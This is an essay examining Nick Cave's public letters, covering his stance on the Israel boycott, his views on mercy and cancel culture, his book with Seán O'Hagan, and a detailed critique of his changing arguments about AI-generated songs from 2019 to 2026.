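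Cave's letter to Eno is more careful than the press conference. In *Nick Cave shares letter he sent to Brian Eno*, O'Connor (2018) quoted Cave as saying that he did not support the Israeli government, that playing in a country did not endorse its politics, and that he had raised about £150,000 for Palestinian children. He nevertheless called the cultural boycott "cowardly and shameful". In a note below the letter, he described Eno as his hero and wondered whether the band had done the right thing. In a passage that Resident Advisor also printed, he wrote that he could not answer that question, but that he could not treat his Israeli fans with contempt.

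The critics have the better argument about silencing, since they asked Cave not to play and he played. His point about the fans is stronger, and he returned to it in August 2024, during the war in Gaza. Red Pepper's *The progressive musicians putting profit over Palestine* had by then accused him and Radiohead of "profound cynicism" for keeping quiet. The Independent's *Nick Cave calls out Roger Waters for 'deeply damaging' attitude* reported his view that a boycott punishes ordinary people for their government's actions and helps that government claim the whole world is against it.

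But the Bad Seeds had cancelled concerts in Russia as well as Ukraine in 2022, so ordinary Russians lost a concert too. Unless the reasons were purely practical, Cave has not applied his principle everywhere. Far Out's *Nick Cave responds to "double standard" over Palestine views* reported a related charge from a reader named Ahmet, who told Cave that the band had declared its solidarity with the Ukrainians but never with the Palestinians.

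### Mercy and "cancel culture"

In August 2020, one reader asked Cave what mercy was and another asked what he thought of cancel culture. He answered them together in *Issue #109*. Cave (2020) wrote that mercy starts from the admission that everyone is imperfect. He argued that people who can count on mercy will risk saying something mistaken, correct themselves and sometimes arrive at a better idea, while a society without it becomes fearful and vindictive. He described cancel culture as a refusal to engage with uncomfortable ideas and called it "mercy's antithesis". He thought political correctness had begun honourably but had become "the unhappiest religion in the world", with a religion's certainty but no means of redemption.

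Stereogum's *Nick Cave Addresses "Cancel Culture"* remarked that nobody would be shocked to hear this from a 62-year-old white man whose songs explore dark obsessions. Cave had a personal stake, because he has faced accusations of misogyny for much of his career and had refused in the Files earlier that year to alter old lyrics to suit "pearl-clutchers". In contrast, spiked's *Nick Cave is right about the cruelty of cancel culture* (2024) praised his bravery and quoted a 2019 letter in which he said he was repelled by the "doctrinal sureness" of woke claims, however virtuous the intentions.

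The mercy letter's weakness is its lack of examples. Cave doesn't name anyone who was cancelled or say what they had done, so a reader can't tell whether he is asking for mercy for a clumsy joke or something much worse. He also says nothing about the people hurt by what was said or done. He repeated his complaint about a lack of mercy in a 2024 interview, which Mouriquand (2024) reported approvingly in *Nick Cave addresses cancel culture's 'lack of mercy'*.

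### *Faith, Hope and Carnage*

By 2022 the Files had been Cave's main way of talking to the public for several years. He began giving interviews again that September, as New Hit Singles' *Nick Cave explains why he's decided to start doing interviews again* reported, around the publication of *Faith, Hope and Carnage*. The book is itself a long interview, which Cave and the journalist Seán O'Hagan edited from more than forty hours of recorded conversation, much of it by telephone during the pandemic. Unlike correspondents to the Files, O'Hagan could return to a question when an answer didn't satisfy him. He is also Cave's friend, so the questioning isn't hostile.

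Part of the book concerns how Arthur's death changed the way Cave works, according to The A.V. Club's *After losing two sons, Nick Cave says commiseration with fans has been a doorway to healing*. Cave told the *New York Times* that he tries to write from the view that something "absolutely shattering" can also be "redemptive and beautiful", though he does not say that it always is. By his own account he had work, a marriage and a sympathetic audience to bring him back, and many bereaved people have none of these.

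Cave tells O'Hagan that doubt is part of his faith, and that the searching may itself be the religious experience. He describes improvising with Ellis in similar terms, as trusting that something will turn up. Cave felt responsible for his son Arthur, as a parent would, and made *Ghosteen* partly to ask for his forgiveness. The letter on mercy seems less like a political statement given that Cave himself wanted to be forgiven. Reviewers mostly admired *Faith, Hope and Carnage*.

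### Later letters

After Cave answered an especially painful letter in early 2024, two readers asked whether answering such letters was cathartic or therapeutic for him. In *Issue #271*, Cave (2024) said it was not, though it may have been at the start. He now regards it as a duty. He tries to practise compassion, by which he means wanting to help, rather than empathy, which would mean feeling the other person's pain himself. The work has brought out a "ministering impulse" in him that makes him proud and somewhat embarrassed. According to Far Out's *How The Red Hand Files have fundamentally changed Nick Cave*, he said at a public event that year that nobody could write such letters week after week without changing fundamentally.

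His beliefs may also have become firmer. In 2018 he told Cynthia that the spirits were essentially ideas. In March 2026 a father who wanted to write songs about his dead son asked him how to begin. In *Issue #356*, Cave (2026) replied with what he admitted were sketchy ideas about consciousness, which he feels exists both inside and outside people, as an intelligent energy in all things.

A month earlier he had defended the film director Wim Wenders, who had said at the Berlin film festival that artists are the opposite of politics. In *Issue #355*, Cave (2026) accepted that art can draw attention to injustice, but wrote that it is "more than a tool or a weapon" and that great art exists for its own sake. This view fits his refusal to use concerts as a sanction. He was less merciful about the collapse of Adelaide Writers' Week, an Australian literary festival, which he called an "almost cosmic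 display of stupidity" in the same letter.

The press still reports on the Files. On 2 December 2026, Stereogum's *Nick Cave Hates Tribute Albums* (2026) covered a letter about Shane MacGowan, the singer of the Pogues, as did Gleadow's *Nick Cave shares plan for 'lost recording' album after he dies* (2026). Cave had got out of bed with flu to sing at MacGowan's funeral in 2023 and arrived when it was nearly over. He asked the band not to play, but they ignored him and played beautifully, and for those few minutes he felt close to his friend. When MacGowan's widow later invited him to record a song for a tribute album, he declined because he thought it would take something away from the funeral. He also asked that nobody release a tribute or "lost recordings" album when he dies.

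## What Cave has said about AI and songwriting, 2019 to 2026

Cave had been writing the Red Hand Files for about four months when Peter, a reader in Ljubljana, asked him whether AI would ever be able to write a good song. He has returned to the subject several times since. His letters make different arguments, some much better than others, though the press usually reports each letter as another attack on AI.

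### Awe and limits

On 25 January 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT came out, Reid (2019) reported in the Music Network on Cave's answer to Peter in Issue #22 of the Red Hand Files. The *Spectator* later reprinted the answer as *Why AI will never write a great song* (2020). Cave was responding to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who predicts in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* that AI will write better songs than people. According to Cave's summary, Harari thinks people listen to songs to feel certain things, so an AI that had mapped someone's mind could write songs that produced those feelings more precisely than any human could.

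Cave grants nearly all of this. He thinks AI could conceivably write a song as good as Nirvana's "Smells Like Teen Spirit", or one that makes people feel even more excited and rebellious. But he thinks a great song does something else as well. His argument is roughly this:

1. A great song inspires awe.
2. Awe comes from a limited person's audacity in reaching beyond their limits.
3. AI has unlimited potential, so it has no limits to reach beyond.
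4. Therefore AI could write a good song, but not a great one.

Cave ties awe "almost exclusively" to people overcoming their limits, which allows some exceptions, but people also feel awe at thunderstorms and mountains, which nobody made. His examples are a bigger problem for his argument. He says that when we listen to music we are hearing Beethoven compose while almost deaf, Iggy Pop smear himself in peanut butter and Jimi Hendrix set fire to his guitar. These are mostly stories about musicians, and someone who had never heard them could still love the records. So at least some of the awe comes from what listeners already know. If listeners supply that much of the meaning, it is harder to see why they couldn't supply it to a song by a machine.

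Cave got the idea that AI has unlimited potential from reading Yuval Noah Harari. Four years later, his readers sent him lyrics that ChatGPT had written in his style. He thought they were bad, which is some evidence against the idea.

### "In the style of Nick Cave"

After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, dozens of people sent Cave songs it had written in his style. He published one, from Mark in Christchurch, in *Issue #218* (2023) and wrote, "This song sucks." The singer is a sinner and a saint, a hunter and his prey, with angels' blood on his hands. The song reads like a list of what someone might expect in a Nick Cave song. Its chorus appears three times with the same words, whereas in "The Mercy Seat" small changes to the chorus tell the story.

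Cave accepted that ChatGPT might in time create a song that was "on the surface, indistinguishable from an original", but said it would still be replication, a copy of how songs sound. He wrote that songs arise out of suffering, by which he meant the inner struggle of making them. ChatGPT, in his words, "has been nowhere, it has endured nothing", so it has no struggle for a listener to recognise as their own.

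Cave also repeated that ChatGPT has no limitations to transcend, just after calling its song terrible. If ChatGPT can't write a decent lyric, it has limitations. He needs to say that ChatGPT doesn't feel them, and he does so elsewhere in the letter: "as far as I know, algorithms don't feel." This is a better argument than the one he gave Peter, but it depends on whether AI has experiences, so Cave was right to hedge.

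MusicRadar asked ChatGPT to respond to Cave's criticism. The response was that a generated song might lack the personal significance of a human one but could still be meaningful "to those who hear it". Cave could agree that listeners find meaning in such a song and still say that nobody meant anything by it.

A harder objection is that a lot of much-loved pop has slight lyrics. Little Richard's "Tutti Frutti" opens with a nonsense shout, and it would be strange to look for suffering in it. Some of Cave's own best work also came quickly. The Bad Seeds recorded "Stagger Lee" within minutes of his reading the words, and he improvised the music that became "Red Right Hand". Cave could reply that years of work lay behind those few minutes, and that in "Tutti Frutti" the struggle is in the voice. That may be true, but if "struggle" covers a two-minute take, a nonsense lyric and six months on "The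 Mercy Seat", it comes close to meaning whatever human songwriters do, and then his argument is only that machines aren't human.

In March 2023 Amanda Petrusich of the *New Yorker* asked Cave whether ChatGPT's failure to write good lyrics might make people value art more (The Line of Best Fit, *Nick Cave expands on his ChatGPT opinion*). He began his answer, "My objection is not with AI in general" (also in Exclaim!, *Nick Cave expands his thoughts on AI lyrics*). He was disappointed that smart people thought the artistic act "so mundane that it can be replicated by a machine" (quoted more fully in MusicTech, *Nick Cave criticises ChatGPT again*). He added that a songwriter learns something about himself from writing a good song, a similar point to one he had made in his lecture on love songs.

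### The argument from Genesis

Cave's next letter on the subject, Issue #248, was about the person who writes the song. VICE's *Can Someone Please Figure Out Nick Cave's True Feelings About AI?* dates it to August 2023. A reader named Leon had been talking to a songwriter who used ChatGPT for his lyrics because it was "faster and easier". Leon wanted to know what was wrong with that, according to *Nick Cave Unloads on Musicians Using ChatGPT to Write Songs* (Al-Sibai, 2023).

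Cave replied with the story of the creation. Counting Star Sheep's *This letter from Nick Cave is life when it comes to creativity* reproduces his letter in full. God made the world in six days and rested on the seventh, and Cave takes this rest as a sign that the work took effort. In his reading, the struggle gives the world its meaning, and God saw that the world was good because making it had required something of him. Cave argues that ChatGPT treats such effort as an inconvenience between the user and the product. He wrote that Leon's acquaintance should "fucking desist if he wants to continue calling himself a songwriter".

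Someone who doesn't believe that God made the world has no reason to accept this, and believers may have trouble with it too. In Genesis God makes light by saying so, and Jews and Christians have mostly taken him to be all-powerful. In 2019 Cave argued that unlimited potential leaves nothing to transcend and therefore nothing to be in awe of. By that reasoning, an all-powerful God's creation shouldn't inspire awe either. Cave avoids this problem only by saying that God struggled, which Genesis barely hints at.

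Cave also makes an argument in the letter that doesn't depend on God. Over the four months he spent writing "Far from Me", he learned something about the relationship it describes that he would have missed if he had asked for a finished lyric in the first week. This seems right, and it is a good reason for a songwriter not to ask ChatGPT for finished lyrics. It applies much less to the audience, who didn't go through those four months in either case.

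### A gothic song about a banana

Cave had so far written mostly about lyrics. In May 2024, during an interview in Sydney, he asked a journalist from the *Australian* whether he had looked at Suno, an AI music generator that a reader of the Files had told Cave about. According to Stockhead's *What happens when AI music tools infiltrate the art of songwriting*, a reprint of the newspaper's feature, Cave had asked it for a dark, slow, gothic song about a banana. Fifteen seconds later he had "The Dying Peel", which he said had a good chorus. Its lyrics carried the joke through extended metaphors about blackening skin. He then asked for a death metal song about the Rape of Nanking and lost interest halfway through. He was amazed at first, then depressed and nauseous.

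The newspaper published some of his remarks that August. Mouriquand's *Nick Cave on the 'unbelievably disturbing' impact of AI in music* highlights Cave's fear that AI would have a humiliating effect on people, who would stop caring about artistic struggle and accept whatever it produced. Cave also told the *Australian* that people would be "in awe of the banal". In 2019 he had thought awe was the one thing AI could not inspire, but by 2024 he worried that it would and that people wouldn't mind.

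Cave said he was not worried about his own job, which sets him apart from much of the music business. APRA AMCOS, the Australian body that collects songwriters' royalties, received 4,200 responses to a survey of its members, and Stockhead reports that 82 per cent of music creators feared AI could affect their ability to make a living. Songwriters also object to how companies train these systems. When the American record industry sued Suno, Suno's lawyers said the training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. Duke University's *When the studio lets the algorithm in* compares song generators with photography, which threatened portrait painters without using their labour, and considers Suno worse because it was trained on the work of songwriters who never agreed to this. Cave's main letters on AI don't mention consent or pay.

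In the interview, Cave disputed the best-known argument for song generators, that they let untrained people make music. Suno's homepage invites visitors to "make any song you can imagine". Cave called this "democratisation of art" a lie, arguing that in future nobody will be able to make a great song and the machine will do it for them. He is right about "The Dying Peel", since he typed seven words and it would be odd to call him its composer.

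But people also use these tools in ways that involve more work. Needham (2026), in *Nick Cave on AI tools for songwriters*, suggests that the tools devalue the work of good songwriters while helping bad ones produce something better than they could alone. Based on her own experiments, she thinks AI can also be joyful when it extends an idea someone already has. For example, someone who writes their own words but can't play an instrument might use Suno to hear them sung. Cave was once in a similar position. He had the words to "Tupelo" and a single chord, and needed Mick Harvey to find the rest. Harvey had opinions, and the song changed because of them. Someone using Suno never has to find a collaborator like Harvey, which is a real loss. But many people don't know anyone like that, and Cave doesn't discuss them.

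He was less sure of himself in Big Issue's *The worst had happened*, also from August 2024. He said people would eventually be able to generate a Nick Cave song as good as his own or better, though it would have "no intrinsic meaning". He suspected that most people don't care, and that artistic struggle might be an artists' indulgence. He described himself as "some old guy crying in the wilderness".

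### The "Tupelo" video

In July 2025 Andrew Dominik, who had made two documentaries about Cave, rang to say he had sent him a present for the fortieth anniversary of "Tupelo", a video in which Dominik had used AI to animate archive photographs, many of them of Elvis Presley. Cave (2025) recounts in *Issue #332* that he hadn't known about the video and was doubtful, but Dominik told him to "suspend your fucking prejudices and take a look". Cave watched it twice, then showed it to his wife. He found it "soulful, moving, and entirely original", with an Elvis who seemed to have come back from the dead, and wrote that his view of AI as an artistic device had softened: "To some extent, my mind was changed." He was answering a reader who had asked whether changing one's mind is a sign of weakness, and he told them it is a strength.

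The music press reacted badly. Stereogum's writer refused to watch the video. VICE asked how to tell flexibility from dropping a principle "at the first sign of something kind of cool", and complained that Cave had ignored AI's environmental cost and its use in spreading misinformation. Far Out's *Is AI hypocrisy the final straw?* was angrier. Its writer disagreed with Cave about several things, including Israel, but had counted on him to stay firm about AI.

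In August a reader called Graham accused Cave of selling his soul and asked if he slept well knowing he was going to hell. Cave, who was answering fifty questions with about a word each, replied with a "Zzzz" emoji, according to an *NME* story that the blog moviesindia90 reposted as *Nick Cave teases "massive" Bad Seeds Brighton show for 2026* (2025). Another reader, Carol, said that seeing the young Elvis had made her cry and asked if that wasn't lovely, and Cave said yes.

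Far Out's charge of hypocrisy is too strong. It says Cave insisted in 2023 that AI had no place in art and could never be deeply affecting. But he had conceded in 2019 that an AI song might move people more than a human one, and had told the *New Yorker* that he didn't object to AI in general.

Cave praised the video for how it affected him and Susie. He didn't say how long Dominik had worked on it, what had gone wrong or what Dominik had thrown away, though by the standard of Issue #248 those details should matter most. Someone who cried at a Suno song could defend it the same way, and Cave would presumably tell them that they had been moved by something empty.

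Cave can consistently praise the video and condemn song generators. Dominik had an idea about the song, chose the photographs and built them into a story that ends with a crucifixion and a resurrection. A Suno user can get a whole song without making any decision after the first sentence. Cave makes only part of this distinction. In the same letter he objects to writers who have language models do their creative work, and to platforms that eliminate the artistic process "entirely". A reader can infer that Dominik did his own creative work, but Cave never says so. The only defence in the letter is Dominik's remark that AI is "a tool, like any other", which Leon's songwriter could also say about ChatGPT.

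### "Too good"

By April 2026 Cave no longer expected to hear any difference between AI songs and human ones. When David, a reader in Honolulu, asked if he had used AI music tools, Cave replied in Issue #359 that he despaired of song generators because they were, or soon would be, "too good". Their songs would be identical to human ones in presentation, "perhaps even superior", but would have no soul. He conceded that he might be "hopelessly out of touch" about the tools' benefits, but accused musicians of sleepwalking.

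The musicians in the *Australian*'s feature seem fairly aware of the issue. Winston McCall of the metal band Parkway Drive called AI music soulless and said it ripped people off. Dexter Holland of the Offspring asked ChatGPT to improve one of his lyrics, got something useless, and concluded that musicians were safe for now. If the results improve, Holland will lose his reason for feeling safe and Cave's objection will become more urgent.

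In the same letter, Cave answers Leonie, in Berlin, who had asked why anyone should bother in a meaningless world. He thinks music consoles people like her because they perceive in it, "on some level", the songwriter's struggle and victory. This is hard to reconcile with what he told David, because if two songs sound identical, nobody can hear the struggle in only one of them.

Listeners already find it hard to tell AI-generated music from human music. In a 2025 survey for the streaming service Deezer, the polling firm Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries and asked them which were entirely AI-generated, and 97 per cent failed. A listening test only shows that songs sound alike, which Cave had conceded, so it can't refute his claim about where a song comes from. Cynthia, who wrote to him about her dead father and sister, would surely have minded if ChatGPT had written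 his reply, even if every word had been the same.

The survey is evidence against the idea that people hear the struggle in the music itself. It seems more likely that they need to believe a person made it. If so, a machine's song falsely credited to a person would console Leonie just as well until she found out, and Cave should care a good deal about labelling, which he doesn't mention.

### "The Great Cancellator"

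In Issue #381 of the Red Hand Files, on 9 November 2026, Cave answered two readers together. Nuno, in Porto, asked whether we should separate the art from the artist. Catherine, in Bristol, had watched a documentary about AI and asked if he was a "doomer or boomer". Cave told Nuno that art and artist are as inseparable as waves and the sea, and that a murderer like Caravaggio could still paint something radiant. He said song generators had now separated the two by getting rid of the artist. He called Suno "the Great Cancellator" and suggested that people who want to be rid of problematic artists should celebrate.

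This argument is weak, because people who object to an artist's behaviour don't generally want a world without artists. Cave could have made a stronger objection, which is that Suno uses the work of the flawed, messy people he was defending without crediting them. Its lawyers say Suno was trained on nearly all the decent recordings on the open internet. He also called the fifteen-second song an affront to any songwriter who has "earned the right to create a song", but nobody should have stopped the schoolboys at Caulfield Grammar from playing Bowie covers before they had earned anything.

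In a more modest answer to Catherine, Cave said AI may save the world, annihilate it, "or do something in between. I don't know." He was certain only about song generators, which he sees as a sign of AI's "demonic potential" to cut people off from the divine. Euronews's *'Our final, most soul-destroying humiliation'* (2026) took its headline from his remarks about them.

Cave ended by saying that these platforms promise to rid the world of artists altogether. Deezer has reported receiving tens of thousands of fully AI-generated tracks a day, but they make up a very small share of its streams. In 2024, Cave's manager had tried to reassure him that people would still want "the real thing". So far they mostly do, though Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, and new songs by unknown humans also get few listeners.
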